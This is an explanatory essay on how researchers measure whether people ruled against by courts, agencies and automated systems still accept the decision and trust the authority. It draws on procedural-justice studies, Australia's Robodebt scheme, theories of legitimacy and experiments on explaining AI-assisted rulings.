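# Measuring whether people still trust a system after it rules against them

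## What it means to accept a decision that goes against you

Researchers who study courts, elections and public agencies often judge an authority by how the people it ruled against respond. Winners have an easy reason to approve of an authority that decided in their favour, so researchers learn little about the authority from their approval. But if losers still treat the decision as valid and trust the body that made it, the result alone cannot explain why. The approach is about fifty years old, and it has a new use now that automated systems refuse benefits, remove posts and screen job applicants, and people disagree about whether to regard that power as rightful.

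An invented case brings out the difficulty. An agency uses an automated system to decide applications for a monthly benefit, and the system refuses one applicant. She receives a letter with the refusal, a one-line reason and, on the back, the steps for an appeal. She does nothing, and after 90 days her right to appeal lapses. Her silence could mean any of these:

- She agrees. Her income was over the limit and she half expected the refusal.
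- She disagrees, but she thinks her application got a fair look and lets the matter rest.
- She is resigned, and expects that nothing she writes will change the answer.
- She never turned the letter over and does not know that she can appeal.
- She fears that an appeal will lead the agency to re-examine her housing payment.
- An appeal would cost her a day's wages and require payslips she no longer has.

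The agency's database records "no appeal" whatever a person's reason for not appealing. The lack of an appeal reflects somewhat well on the system if the person agreed with the decision or trusted the process, but not if they had given up, didn't know they could appeal, were afraid to, or were put off by the cost.

### The basic terms

An *adverse decision* is a ruling that goes against what the affected person wanted, whether or not it is correct. *Outcome favourability* is how closely a decision matches what the person wanted. It comes in degrees, since getting half a benefit is better than getting none. It also need not follow self-interest, since a voter can oppose a tax cut that would make her richer.

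*Procedural justice* is the fairness of the way an authority reaches a decision. People commonly judge it by voice (whether they could put their case), neutrality, respect and explanation. Their judgement can differ from the *objective procedure*, which is what the decision-maker actually did. For example, if an agency added a comment box to its form but discarded the comments unread, applicants would wrongly feel that they had a voice.

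*Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that those who hold power over them use it rightfully. Power has *normative legitimacy* if it is actually justified, whatever people believe about it.

*Acceptance* is a person's willingness, expressed in words or actions, to let a decision against them stand and to abide by it. *Losers' consent* is the broader willingness of people on the losing side to keep treating both the decision and the process as valid. For example, an applicant might accept one refusal but lose faith in the whole process after her third.

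Four quantities measure these ideas. Suppose the agency's system has refused 1,000 people, and a later audit finds that 800 of the refusals were correct and 200 were wrong.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Invented figures |
|---|---|---|
| Trust retention | Of the losing people who trusted the system before the ruling, the share who still trust it afterwards | 420 of 600, or 70% |
| Appeal rate | Appeals filed divided by adverse decisions made | 40 of 1,000, or 4% |
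| Overturn rate | Appeals that succeed divided by appeals decided | 18 of 36, or 50% |
| Right-wrong acceptance gap | Acceptance among people correctly ruled against, minus acceptance among people wrongly ruled against | 60% minus 55%, or 5 percentage points |

The system wrongly refused 200 people, and appeals have corrected 18 of those refusals. An official who saw only the appeal rate might miss this and be pleased. The small acceptance gap is even worse news, because it means people let wrong refusals stand almost as readily as right ones.

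### Where the idea came from

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker began the modern research with laboratory versions of legal disputes, described in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They compared adversarial hearings, where each side presents its own evidence, with inquisitorial ones, where the decision-maker controls the inquiry. Since some participants won and others lost, Thibaut and Walker could test whether even the losers thought a procedure was fair. E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gathered the work that followed in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They also wrote of procedural justice as high or low when they meant that participants felt the process was fair or unfair, a habit that has caused trouble since. Tyler then moved from the laboratory to the public in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed Chicago residents about the police and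 courts to find out whether people who saw those authorities as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, apart from any fear of punishment.

Political scientists have also studied how people respond to losing, in their case losing elections. In *Losers' Consent* (2005), Christopher Anderson and co-authors examined voters whose side had lost. Democracy depends on those voters accepting the result, because the winners have no reason to dispute it.

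The two traditions deal with different kinds of loss. Someone who votes for a losing party shares the loss with millions of others and can hope to win next time. A refused applicant loses alone to an authority that holds all the files, often on a question that will not come up again. She is therefore closer to Thibaut and Walker's litigants than to Anderson's voters, and the political idea of consent fits her case only loosely.

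### Five measurements that people confuse

Agencies and researchers measure losers' responses in at least five ways, and they often report one under the name of another.

*Satisfaction* is how pleased a person is with the result or with the handling of the case. Agencies like it because it is cheap to collect and helps them find slow queues and unreadable letters. Among people who lose, it is poor evidence of deeper attitudes, such as whether they think the agency had any right to decide. Disappointment with the result lowers the score however good the process was, and a friendly helpline can raise it without changing those attitudes.

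To measure whether an applicant accepts a refusal, a researcher has to ask whether the applicant is willing to let that refusal stand. A yes is evidence only that this person accepts this ruling. It doesn't establish whether they would accept later rulings, or prove that the refusal was correct, because people also accept mistakes they have no way of spotting. A badly worded question will fail to separate acceptance ("I am willing to let it stand") from resignation ("There is nothing I can do about it").

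*Trust in the decision-maker* is an expectation about future conduct, for example that the system would treat the same applicant honestly and competently next year. Trust that lasts after a refusal supports a claim about the institution's standing, which acceptance of a single ruling cannot do. Researchers can tell whether trust lasted only if they also measured it before the refusal, and even lasting trust may be undeserved. Trust also does not imply acceptance, because an applicant who trusts the agency to admit mistakes has a good reason to appeal.

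*Compliance* is behaviour, such as paying a bill, leaving a flat or deleting a post. It shows that an authority gets what it demands, but not why, because a frightened person and a persuaded one may both pay the bill. Compliance can hardly be measured in the invented benefit case, since the refusal takes effect whether or not the applicant cooperates.

*Not appealing* is the easiest of the five to count, because the agency already has the number. It shows how many refusals were never reviewed. To interpret it as agreement, a researcher would have to establish that the applicant understood the refusal, knew about the appeal, could afford it and thought it might work. For many people, at least one of these is false.

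### Robodebt: payment without a lawful debt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a large automated scheme, known publicly as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits through Centrelink, its benefits agency. Officials relied on compliance and a low appeal rate, but the decisions turned out to have no basis in law.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) described how the Robodebt scheme worked. It took a person's income from tax office data, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink each fortnight. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who failed to do so sufficiently received a debt.

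The flaw was in the averaging. Someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and live on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 for each. The system then wrongly counts A$500 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits.

The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. According to Beach, it had asserted at least A$1.763 billion of these debts against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government therefore got money from about 88 per cent of the people it pursued, but that figure overstates compliance, because some of them never did anything that could be called complying. Its methods included deducting money from later benefits, garnishing tax returns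 and taking money from bank accounts.

At a Senate hearing reported by Crikey (2017), the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, nonetheless took the position that a person who began a payment plan had conceded the debt. A senior official, Marc Mowbray-d'Arbela, said of such people, "If they started repaying [the debt] then we accept it at face value." The department did not review those debts, which made errors in them harder to detect, even though it had encouraged people to start paying while they were still disputing the amount.

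The appeal figures were misleading in a similar way. Cases about Centrelink debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the independent body that reviewed such decisions, rose from 3,387 in 2015–16 to 4,354 in 2016–17. The department denied that the automated scheme caused the rise. It said that people took 0.1 per cent of the automated cases to the tribunal, compared with 0.7 per cent under the manual process a year earlier. The Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts* reproduces the department's statement from a Senate committee's 2017 inquiry. The department used the comparison only to explain the tribunal's caseload, and the 0.1 per cent figure was early, because people had to go through internal reviews before going to the tribunal. Still, judged by appeal rate at that point, the unlawful automated process would have looked far better than the manual one.

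Evidence to the same inquiry helps explain why people paid. Many did not know that they could ask for a reassessment. The National Union of Students described a "massive fear" among students that disputing a debt would affect their later payments. One woman in South Australia had a debt of about A$14,000, which the department halved after lawyers stepped in. She did not believe she owed the remaining A$7,000, but she paid it because the process had exhausted her. Others paid because an outstanding debt blocked the benefit advances they needed to meet large bills. Financial counsellors and community lawyers told a later hearing that people with low literacy often accepted debts they thought were wrong, according to The Canberra Times' *Robo-debt word causing anxiety, not Centrelink debt system*. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*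 reports that some people did not know they had a debt because they had moved house or no longer checked their government inbox.

The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of the 2017 report, also mentions people who started paying simply because they thought the government would not make a mistake. They accepted the decision because they trusted the authority, not because they were afraid or worn out, and a survey would have correctly recorded them as accepting it. Nobody knows how many there were. The evidence comes from witnesses and from organisations that help people in difficulty, who would meet frightened or exhausted people far more often than trusting ones.

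The courts' verdict on the scheme did not depend on any of these motives. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, declared that a debt decision was not valid if it relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income. Beach describes some people who, after a proper recalculation, did owe at least as much as the government had recovered from them. Even for them the original decision had no lawful basis, so a person can owe the money and still be right to object to how the authority arrived at the debt. Under the settlement that Beach approved in June 2026, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million, on top of about A$112 million from an earlier settlement.

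### Whether belief makes power legitimate

The payers who trusted the scheme raise the question of whether it would have been legitimate if all 381,000 had sincerely believed in it. Better survey wording cannot settle that question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces the descriptive concept of legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber. Under this concept, a regime is legitimate if its people hold certain beliefs about it. Weber wanted to explain why people obey, and for that purpose their beliefs matter whether or not they are true. If Weber's definition is right, a good survey of people the system ruled against measures legitimacy itself. The definition also lets researchers collect data without first defending a moral theory. Its drawback is that a system can be legitimate because it hides how it works. The payers who trusted Robodebt did so because they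 did not know how it worked.

Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, replied that Weber's definition gets the relation between belief and legitimacy wrong. For Beetham, legitimate power must be justifiable in terms of the beliefs people hold, including their beliefs about where authority should come from and what it is for. It must also conform to its own rules, and people must show consent through their actions. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts the criticism in terms of second-order beliefs, saying that Weber's definition includes people's belief that an institution is legitimate but neglects their beliefs about what would make it so.

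The person who paid a Robodebt demand because she believed governments do not make such mistakes presumably also believed that a government should have a legal basis before it demands money, so the scheme failed by her own standard. Beetham's test captures that failure, which a simple count of believers would miss. The test takes much more work to apply, because a researcher has to find out what standards people hold and what the authority actually did, then compare the two. Payment would be weak evidence of consent, since the government could take the money anyway.

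Many political philosophers go further and hold that people's beliefs about whether a power is legitimate do not determine whether it is. On their view, legitimacy depends on whether the power has a sound justification, and a population can be wrong to think it does or wrong to think it doesn't. They can still accept that a legitimate authority sometimes decides wrongly. John Rawls, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, treated legitimacy as a weaker demand than justice, so an institution can be unjust in some respects and still be legitimate. In the benefit case, a wrong refusal would not by itself make the agency's system illegitimate, just as one mistaken verdict does not make a court illegitimate.

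The normative view is hard for agencies to apply because philosophers disagree about what justifies power, and agencies have to act before that is settled. Defenders of Weber can add that belief has some moral weight, because an authority that people believe in can keep order with little force. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) is one attempt to combine the two views. It separates why people put up with power from whether they should, then argues that a social-scientific description can support an evaluation of legitimacy without moral premises. Bernard Williams had earlier made the useful proposal that acceptance of a justification does not count if the power in question produced that acceptance. An automated system comes close to producing acceptance in this way when it writes the letters that explain its own refusals.

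Judging by Robodebt, Beetham's position seems the best guide to measurement. It takes account of what people think, which the purely normative view leaves out, and it gives a reason to check their beliefs against the actual procedure.

### Recognition as a separate aim for AI

Most technical work on making AI systems acceptable concerns *alignment*, which means getting a system to pursue the right objectives and behave safely. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that legitimacy is a separate aim that regulators should pursue in its own right. The public could still reject the authority of a perfectly benevolent system, because people also want to know who set its objectives and by what right. In the benefit case, an audit that found every refusal correct would not show either of these things.

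Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. This is perceived legitimacy, and Abiri says explicitly that it depends on whether people recognise the power as rightful, not on whether they are correct. Abiri credits the definition to Beetham, but it is much closer to the view Beetham was criticising. A regulator who adopts Abiri's definition as written could count the Robodebt payers who trusted the system as a success.

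The main evidence for treating alignment and legitimacy as separate is the history of social media. Platforms let far more people publish and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should govern what others can say and see. This is only partly convincing as proof that a system can be aligned without being legitimate. Wide access and heavy use show that the platforms were useful, but many of their critics would deny that the ranking systems ever pursued the right objectives. The history does support the more modest claim that being useful is not enough to make people recognise a firm's right to govern.

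Abiri proposes three principles for closing the gap. Integration means that bodies the public already regards as authoritative, such as legislatures and agencies, should make the important rules for AI systems. Familiarity means that those bodies should publish rules and reasons in forms that ordinary people in that country can recognise and use. Contestation, the principle closest to the refused applicant's situation, requires a challenge that is easy to file, an impartial review within a published time limit, and a remedy that corrects the outcome. Drawing on an actual case, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, plain-language notice that an agency uses automation, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms.

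Such measures can strengthen people's belief that a system is legitimate without improving anything else. In a study Abiri cites, Fu, Xu and Zhang found that in China legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate to respondents, even the censorship of online speech. The effect was smaller than that of cues about fair treatment. Abiri calls the corresponding danger in AI "legitimacy-washing", where an organisation publishes principles and sets up review boards that constrain nothing. The proposed safeguard is to give reviewers a guaranteed right to the records and the power to change outcomes. This safeguard is part of an agency's objective procedure, and the applicant is in no position to know whether it exists.

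## What research on courts and politics says about people who lose

Before an agency surveys people its system has refused, it needs some idea of what a normal result looks like. Refused applicants will almost always trust the agency less than successful ones do. Fair treatment closes only part of the gap, and researchers disagree about how much. Social psychologists who study courts and workplaces find that fairness matters a great deal, and more to losers than to winners. Swedish researchers ran 28 experiments and concluded that governments gain little acceptance by changing how they decide. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measured different things.

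### Fair treatment counts for more after bad news

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples of people responding to decisions, among them laid-off workers, litigants in arbitration and employees whose firm had just banned smoking. The pattern they found most often is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. Here the effect of fair treatment depends on the outcome. These invented figures for the benefit agency show average trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

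| | Unfair treatment | Fair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit granted | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Benefit refused | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Fair treatment raises trust in the agency by 0.6 points among people who got the benefit and by 1.8 points among people who did not. A refusal lowers trust by 2.2 points if the agency treated people unfairly, but by only 1.0 if it treated them fairly.

Some of the studies behind this pattern measured behaviour. In a 1993 experiment, Greenberg had 102 students do clerical work and underpaid some of them. Greenberg also varied how sound the method behind the pay decision was and how considerately the experimenter treated the students, then recorded how much money they stole. They stole most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. Gilliland and Beckstein surveyed 106 researchers who had submitted papers to the *Journal of Applied Psychology* and been rejected or invited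 to revise. A good explanation did more to make the decision seem fair to rejected authors than to those invited to revise.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss four explanations, all of which assume that bad or unexpected news makes people look for a reason. One is that people resent a bad result when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure gives them no good reason for having missed it. Another is that people put up with a loss today if they expect to do better in future, and a fair procedure gives them grounds to expect that. The difference could matter to a benefit agency, because if people valued fair treatment only for the hope of future gains, it would mean little to an applicant who will never apply again.

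The review reports the direction of the effect but doesn't estimate its size. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a *meta-analysis*, which pools results statistically, because the studies measured too many different things. Their main table includes only studies with a significant interaction on at least one major measure, and a footnote lists several that found none or found the opposite. Some of the studies in the table also offer only weak support. Trevino, for example, tested for 18 interactions in a sample of 79 workers whose supervisors had disciplined them, and only five were significant.

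Later work found that the pattern depends on how much people already trusted the authority. Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in decision-making authorities dictates the form of the interactive relationship*, report three studies in which people with high trust reacted especially badly to an unfair process combined with a bad outcome, as in the invented table. People with low trust reacted especially well to a fair process combined with a good outcome. An agency that people distrust therefore shouldn't count on courtesy to soften its refusals. Trust retention covers only people who trusted the agency beforehand, and an unfair refusal affects those people most.

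Fair treatment can also make people who lose think less of themselves. According to *High Procedural Fairness Heightens the Effect of Outcome Favorability on Self-Evaluations*, a fair process weakens the effect of the outcome on what employees think of the organisation but strengthens its effect on what they think of themselves. An applicant who loses under a process she considers fair has less reason to blame the agency and more reason to blame herself. If a survey asks only how she feels about the whole experience, her answer will mix her opinion of the agency with her opinion of herself.

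### Litigants in a Dutch court

*How Litigants in Dutch Courtrooms Come to Trust Judges* (Grootelaar and van den Bos, 2018) quantifies the pattern among real litigants, whose situation is closer to that of the refused applicant. Between August and December 2015, the researchers approached 827 litigants in the corridor before their hearings at the district court of the Mid-Netherlands, and 483 (58.4 per cent) agreed to take part. Of these, 163 were contesting motoring fines of €23 to €400, 148 faced minor criminal charges, and 172 were challenging decisions by public authorities, mostly about social security.

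The litigants filled in one questionnaire before the hearing and another as they left the courtroom. On seven-point scales, they rated how fairly the judge had treated them (11 items, such as "My opinion was seriously listened to") and how much they trusted the judge (six items). Each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.85 points more trust.

To bring in the outcome, Grootelaar and van den Bos could use only 241 people, because 186 had not yet heard the result and others had skipped questions. Perceived fairness explained 39.8 per cent of the variation in trust among them, against 5.8 per cent for outcome favourability. As Brockner and Wiesenfeld would predict, fairness mattered more after bad news. An extra point of perceived fairness went with 0.75 points more trust when the outcome was relatively unfavourable and 0.51 points more when it was relatively favourable. ("Relatively"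 here means one standard deviation below or above the average.)

The interaction appears in these data but is small, explaining about 1 per cent of the variation in trust. When the researchers separated the types of case, it was significant only for motoring fines, where the two slopes were 0.80 and 0.20. It did not appear in criminal cases. In the administrative cases, which most resemble a benefit refusal, judges usually sent a written decision about six weeks later, and too few litigants gave the answers needed to test the interaction.

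The strong link between fairness and trust comes partly from overlapping questions. Grootelaar and van den Bos found a correlation of 0.79 between the two underlying attitudes. Treating them as separate fit the answers better than merging them, but a litigant who calls the judge impartial and competent (fairness items) has almost said that the judge is reliable (a trust item). The outcome scale also mixes winning with approval of the decision. It combines "I have the feeling I won this case" with "I find this outcome fair" and "I agree with the judge's decision", so someone who lost but thought the judge was right would score higher than someone who lost and was furious. The results stayed the same when the researchers analysed the outcome scale's fairness and personal-benefit items separately, but an "unfavourable" outcome in this study still does not simply mean that the litigant lost.

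Grootelaar and van den Bos also asked litigants how much they had at stake. Those with more at stake trusted the judge less. Fairness was associated with trust among people with a lot at stake (a slope of 0.36) but not among people with little (−0.02). The researchers conclude that treatment matters more when the stakes are high.

Other figures in the same paper make that conclusion doubtful. For litigants with little at stake, it reports slopes of 0.65 when the outcome was favourable and 1.09 when it was unfavourable, so the slope for low-stakes litigants overall should lie between those numbers, well above zero. The researchers had also expected high stakes to strengthen the interaction between fairness and outcome, but when stakes were high, fairness mattered about equally after unfavourable (0.82) and favourable (0.92) outcomes. This contrast between high and low stakes was no longer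 significant once they controlled for case type, since criminal defendants had more to lose than motorists. The study still gives no reason to think that people stop caring about fairness when the decision is important to them.

Two other results bear on whether losing changes how fair a hearing seems. Among litigants who did not yet know the outcome, trust rose with perceived fairness about as steeply (0.91) as among those who did (0.85), so the link can't come only from winners rating everything highly and losers rating everything poorly. But people in administrative cases rated their hearing 5.81 for fairness on the day and 5.45 after the decision arrived. The obvious change between the two ratings was that they had learned the result, though some of the fall could come from the passage of time or from answering by telephone instead of on paper.

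### What losers do when they have a choice

Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993), in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, studied a choice that, unlike a survey answer about trust, had real consequences for litigants. In federal lawsuits over contracts and civil wrongs, the court first sent the parties to an arbitrator, and a litigant could then accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. In two studies, litigants' judgements of how fair the procedure was affected that choice more than the award itself or their opinion of it. Companies relied heavily on fairness judgements, as individuals did, though one might expect companies to calculate instead.

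The award still influenced whether litigants accepted it, but much or all of that influence came through their judgements of fairness. Litigants who disliked their award tended to think the procedure less fair, and those who thought it less fair tended to reject the award. These studies do not show that a better hearing would have kept a case from going to trial.

Payment is another behavioural measure. *Mediation in Small Claims Court* (McEwen and Maiman, 1984) followed contested claims of up to $800 in six Maine courts. Interviewers contacted the parties about four to eight weeks after the case, and asked again at six to eighteen months if the defendant had not paid in full by the first contact. Payment was more voluntary in Maine than under Robodebt, where the government could deduct the money itself. One judge told litigants that it was "not incumbent upon the court to collect the debt",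 and that enforcement was a separate step.

Defendants who reached an agreement through a mediator paid in full in 80.7 per cent of cases, against 44.5 per cent of those who went straight to a judge and lost. A defendant in mediation can turn down the terms, though, which a refused applicant can't do. The 173 defendants whom a judge ordered to pay are a better match for her, including some who had tried mediation first:

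| Defendant's view of the judge's decision | Paid in full | Paid part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Unfair | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| Not known | 28% | 31% | 42% |

Defendants who thought the decision unfair were more than twice as likely to pay nothing. Interviewers asked about the decision rather than the hearing, so the table is weak evidence about procedure. They also asked after some defendants had already paid, and others may have called the decision unfair to excuse not paying. Ability to pay also matters. Across all the cases, 91 per cent of large businesses, professionals and government agencies paid in full, compared with 49 per cent of individuals. The defendants whose views are missing were the least likely to pay in full, so surveys that hear back from only some losers may underrepresent those who comply least.

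McEwen and Maiman attribute much of the difference in payment between mediation and judgment to consent. They could not assign cases at random, but many parties had no say in where their case went. Defendants in mediation paid at similar rates whether they had chosen it (82.2 per cent) or the court had required it (78.0 per cent). Mediated settlements averaged 55 per cent of the original claim, compared with 80 per cent for judgments, so some defendants who settled were paying because they had lost less. But defendants who settled were still more likely to pay something after the researchers allowed for debt size, payment terms and income.

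Neil Vidmar, who studied a similar court in Ontario, thought the cases themselves were the explanation, because a defendant who admits owing part of the money is likely both to settle and to pay. McEwen and Maiman, in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics*, reanalysed some of the Ontario data and concluded that the forum mattered more than any feature of the case. Vidmar analysed the data again in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes* and found that admitted liability was the stronger predictor of outcomes. Later research did not settle the matter. *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* describes mixed results on whether litigants are more satisfied with mediation, and only some studies outside small claims courts found better compliance after mediation.

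### Experiments that change the procedure

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) wanted to know how much acceptance a democratic government can gain by choosing one procedure over another. They ran 27 experiments in Sweden and then another on a sample of the general population. Unlike the court studies, these experiments varied how the authority made its decision.

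Eighteen of the 27 experiments used invented scenarios. Participants read, for example, that their municipality was about to decide whether to ban religious symbols in schools, and said which outcome they preferred. They then learned what the decision was and whether experts, politicians or voters in a referendum had made it. The other nine took place in school classes. The researchers gave each class real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how the class reached its decision. Afterwards, participants rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were "to accept and comply with the decision".

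The analysis covers five causal paths. The estimates below come from the first experiment, in which 312 adult travellers recruited at Gothenburg's central station reacted to a decision made by referendum or by experts. All measures run from 0 to 1.

| Path | Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actual procedure on perceived fairness | 0.285 |
| B | Perceived fairness on acceptance | 0.378 |
| C | Outcome favourability on perceived fairness | 0.196 |
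| D | Outcome favourability on acceptance, directly | 0.323 |
| E | Actual procedure on acceptance, directly | −0.011 |

A procedure can increase acceptance by making the decision seem fairer, and multiplying the estimates for paths A and B gives the size of that effect. Adding the direct effect (path E) gives the total effect of procedure. Switching from experts to a referendum raised acceptance by about a tenth of the scale (0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 ≈ 0.10), while getting the preferred outcome raised it by about four tenths (0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 ≈ 0.40).

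Across 27 experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, the simple average of the total effects was 0.33 for outcome favourability and 0.04 for procedure. The total effect of outcome was statistically significant in all 27 experiments, and that of procedure in only seven. Esaiasson and colleagues say that outcome had about twice the total effect of procedure, but this overstates procedure's relative effect, since only a few of the experiments come close to that ratio. In 25 of the 27, people also judged the process fairer when they got the result they wanted.

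Two of the classroom experiments are especially relevant to the benefit agency. In one, an expert made the decision either with or without letting students discuss it first. The discussion made the process seem fairer (0.166), but its total effect on acceptance was 0.015, indistinguishable from zero in a group of 118. In the other, the class voted, and in some classes the experimenters sided with the losing option and forced a second vote. Acceptance was 0.135 higher in classes with a neutral vote, about half the effect of getting the preferred result. Avoiding blatant bias seems to have increased acceptance more than adding a discussion did.

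Most participants were high-school students, so the team repeated the test with 1,001 Swedes aged 18 to 79 from a randomly recruited panel. The question was whether the respondent's municipality should ban begging, a national controversy at the time. The outcome had a total effect of 0.416. Deciding by referendum instead of by the local council had a total effect of 0.024, which was not significant.

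The experiments have weaknesses that make the individual paths less certain, but these do not much affect the finding that procedure had a small total effect, since that rests on random assignment. Participants in the scenarios only imagined that a decision affected them. In six of the later experiments everyone got the same decision, so winners and losers differed in their opinions as well as in whether they won. The researchers also did not control how fair people thought the process was, so path B is only a correlation, and they acknowledge that perceived fairness and acceptance may influence each other.

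### Why the findings seem to disagree

The court researchers measured *perceived* procedure, while Esaiasson and colleagues changed the *objective* procedure. The two sides agree about perceived fairness, because path B was positive and significant in all 27 experiments. If Esaiasson and colleagues had only surveyed their participants, they too would have reported that people who see a process as fair are much more willing to accept the result. The experiments also show that an authority only partly controls how fair its decisions seem, since the outcome affects this too.

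For a long time, few studies tested whether the actual procedure affects people's acceptance of a decision. When Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness in 2009, they found 52 that experimentally varied the procedure, and only three of those measured acceptance. The appearance of a fair procedure can also be abused, as with a comment box that nobody reads, and MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword".

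The decisions also differ. A Dutch litigant faces a judge who is dealing with her own case, while a ban on begging applies to everyone and a council's choice of procedure isn't about any one resident. Esaiasson and colleagues limit their conclusion to public policy, and they cite Leung, Tong and Lind's suggestion that procedure matters less when people react to policies than when an authority rules on them individually. A benefit refusal is an individual ruling, so the Swedish averages may understate the effect of procedure there. But Esaiasson and colleagues also note that many laboratory experiments resembling individual rulings found far larger effects for outcome than for procedure, and that the researchers treated this as a routine check. The type of decision is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

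Correlation probably accounts for some of the rest. A litigant who already trusted judges may rate both the hearing and the judge highly, in which case the size of the Dutch slopes partly reflects that earlier trust. Random assignment removes this problem, but it doesn't guarantee a fair test of procedure, because an experiment can only show the effect of the procedures it compares. Referendums, elected councils and expert agencies are all respectable ways to decide, so switching between them is a smaller change than an agency going from ignoring evidence to reading it, as the forced second vote suggests.

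The court researchers and the Swedish team also asked about different attitudes: Grootelaar and van den Bos about trust in the judge, and Esaiasson and colleagues about acceptance of one decision. Brockner and Wiesenfeld note that in earlier research, people's satisfaction with a result depended more on the outcome, while their opinion of the institution behind it depended more on the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues likewise allow that fair procedures may build trust over the long term even when they do little to make people accept a particular decision. Better procedures at a benefit agency should therefore raise trust retention more than acceptance, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

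### When people think the outcome is a moral matter

Some losers may not respond to fair treatment at all. Linda Skitka and colleagues have argued that people with a strong moral conviction about the right outcome care little about how an authority reached its decision. In the causal diagram, this would make path D so large for these people that path B hardly matters. Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler disputed this in 2008, arguing that procedure still matters to people with such convictions. Esaiasson and colleagues cite both sides without deciding between them. They also mention survey experiments by Earle and Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States, in which procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the policy issue was important to them.

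Earle and Siegrist's result seems to contradict the Dutch one, in which people with a lot at stake still cared about fairness, but an issue can be important to someone for different reasons. A motorist may badly need to keep her money without thinking that the fine raises any moral question. In the benefit case, an applicant just over the income limit might need the payment urgently and have no objection to the limit. Another might believe that the state must never leave a disabled person without support, or that no machine should decide such things. If Skitka is right, a considerate letter and a careful review could win over the first applicant but not the second. An agency should therefore ask about moral conviction separately from need. Otherwise, it may blame its procedures when people object to the law itself.

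### What size of effect to plan for

The agency can use these results to set rough expectations before it collects data. Acceptance is likely to be far lower among refused applicants than among successful ones. In the Swedish experiments, the gap averaged 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.53, so a gap of that size would not by itself show that the system treats people badly. A strong association between perceived fairness and trust is also normal, with a slope of 0.5 to 0.9 on seven-point scales like those in the Dutch study. The agency should not read such a slope as the effect of anything it did.

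Improvements to the procedure itself will probably have much smaller effects. Across the Swedish experiments, the total effect of procedure on acceptance ranged from about −0.04 to 0.18. Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign that the effect was larger among losers, which conflicts with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern. The agency therefore can't assume that refused applicants will respond more strongly. None of the studies above used an AI system as the decision-maker.

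Suppose the agency tests a better explanation by sending it to a random half of the people it refuses, and that acceptance scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. By the usual rule of thumb, it would need about 900 answers from each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.04, and about 150 for an effect of 0.10. If it surveyed 50 people in each half and found no difference, it would still know almost nothing about whether the explanation helped.

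## How people respond when an AI turns them down

Explanations seem to help people accept AI decisions more than the Swedish results on procedure would suggest. In the newest experiment, people who imagined losing an AI-assisted court case trusted the process much more, and felt less inclined to appeal, if they got an explanation. In other experiments, people usually rated a machine's decision as less fair than the same decision by a human, but specific reasons shrank the difference. Hardly any participants had lost anything themselves, however. Most imagined a refusal or read about someone else's, then said how they would react.

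### Explaining a court ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Participants gave all their answers on seven-point scales.

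| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The changes are large, but trust started very low. With 4 as the midpoint, an explanation moved people from distrust to roughly neutral, and on average they still leaned slightly towards appealing.

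Both explanations reduced the intention to appeal by similar amounts, 0.80 and 0.93 points. A general account of how an AI works doesn't show whether the ruling in a particular case is right, so a large part of the effect may come from getting any explanation at all. The researchers' analysis is consistent with this, as feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust. This estimate is less certain than the main result, because the researchers could vary the explanation but not how respected people felt.

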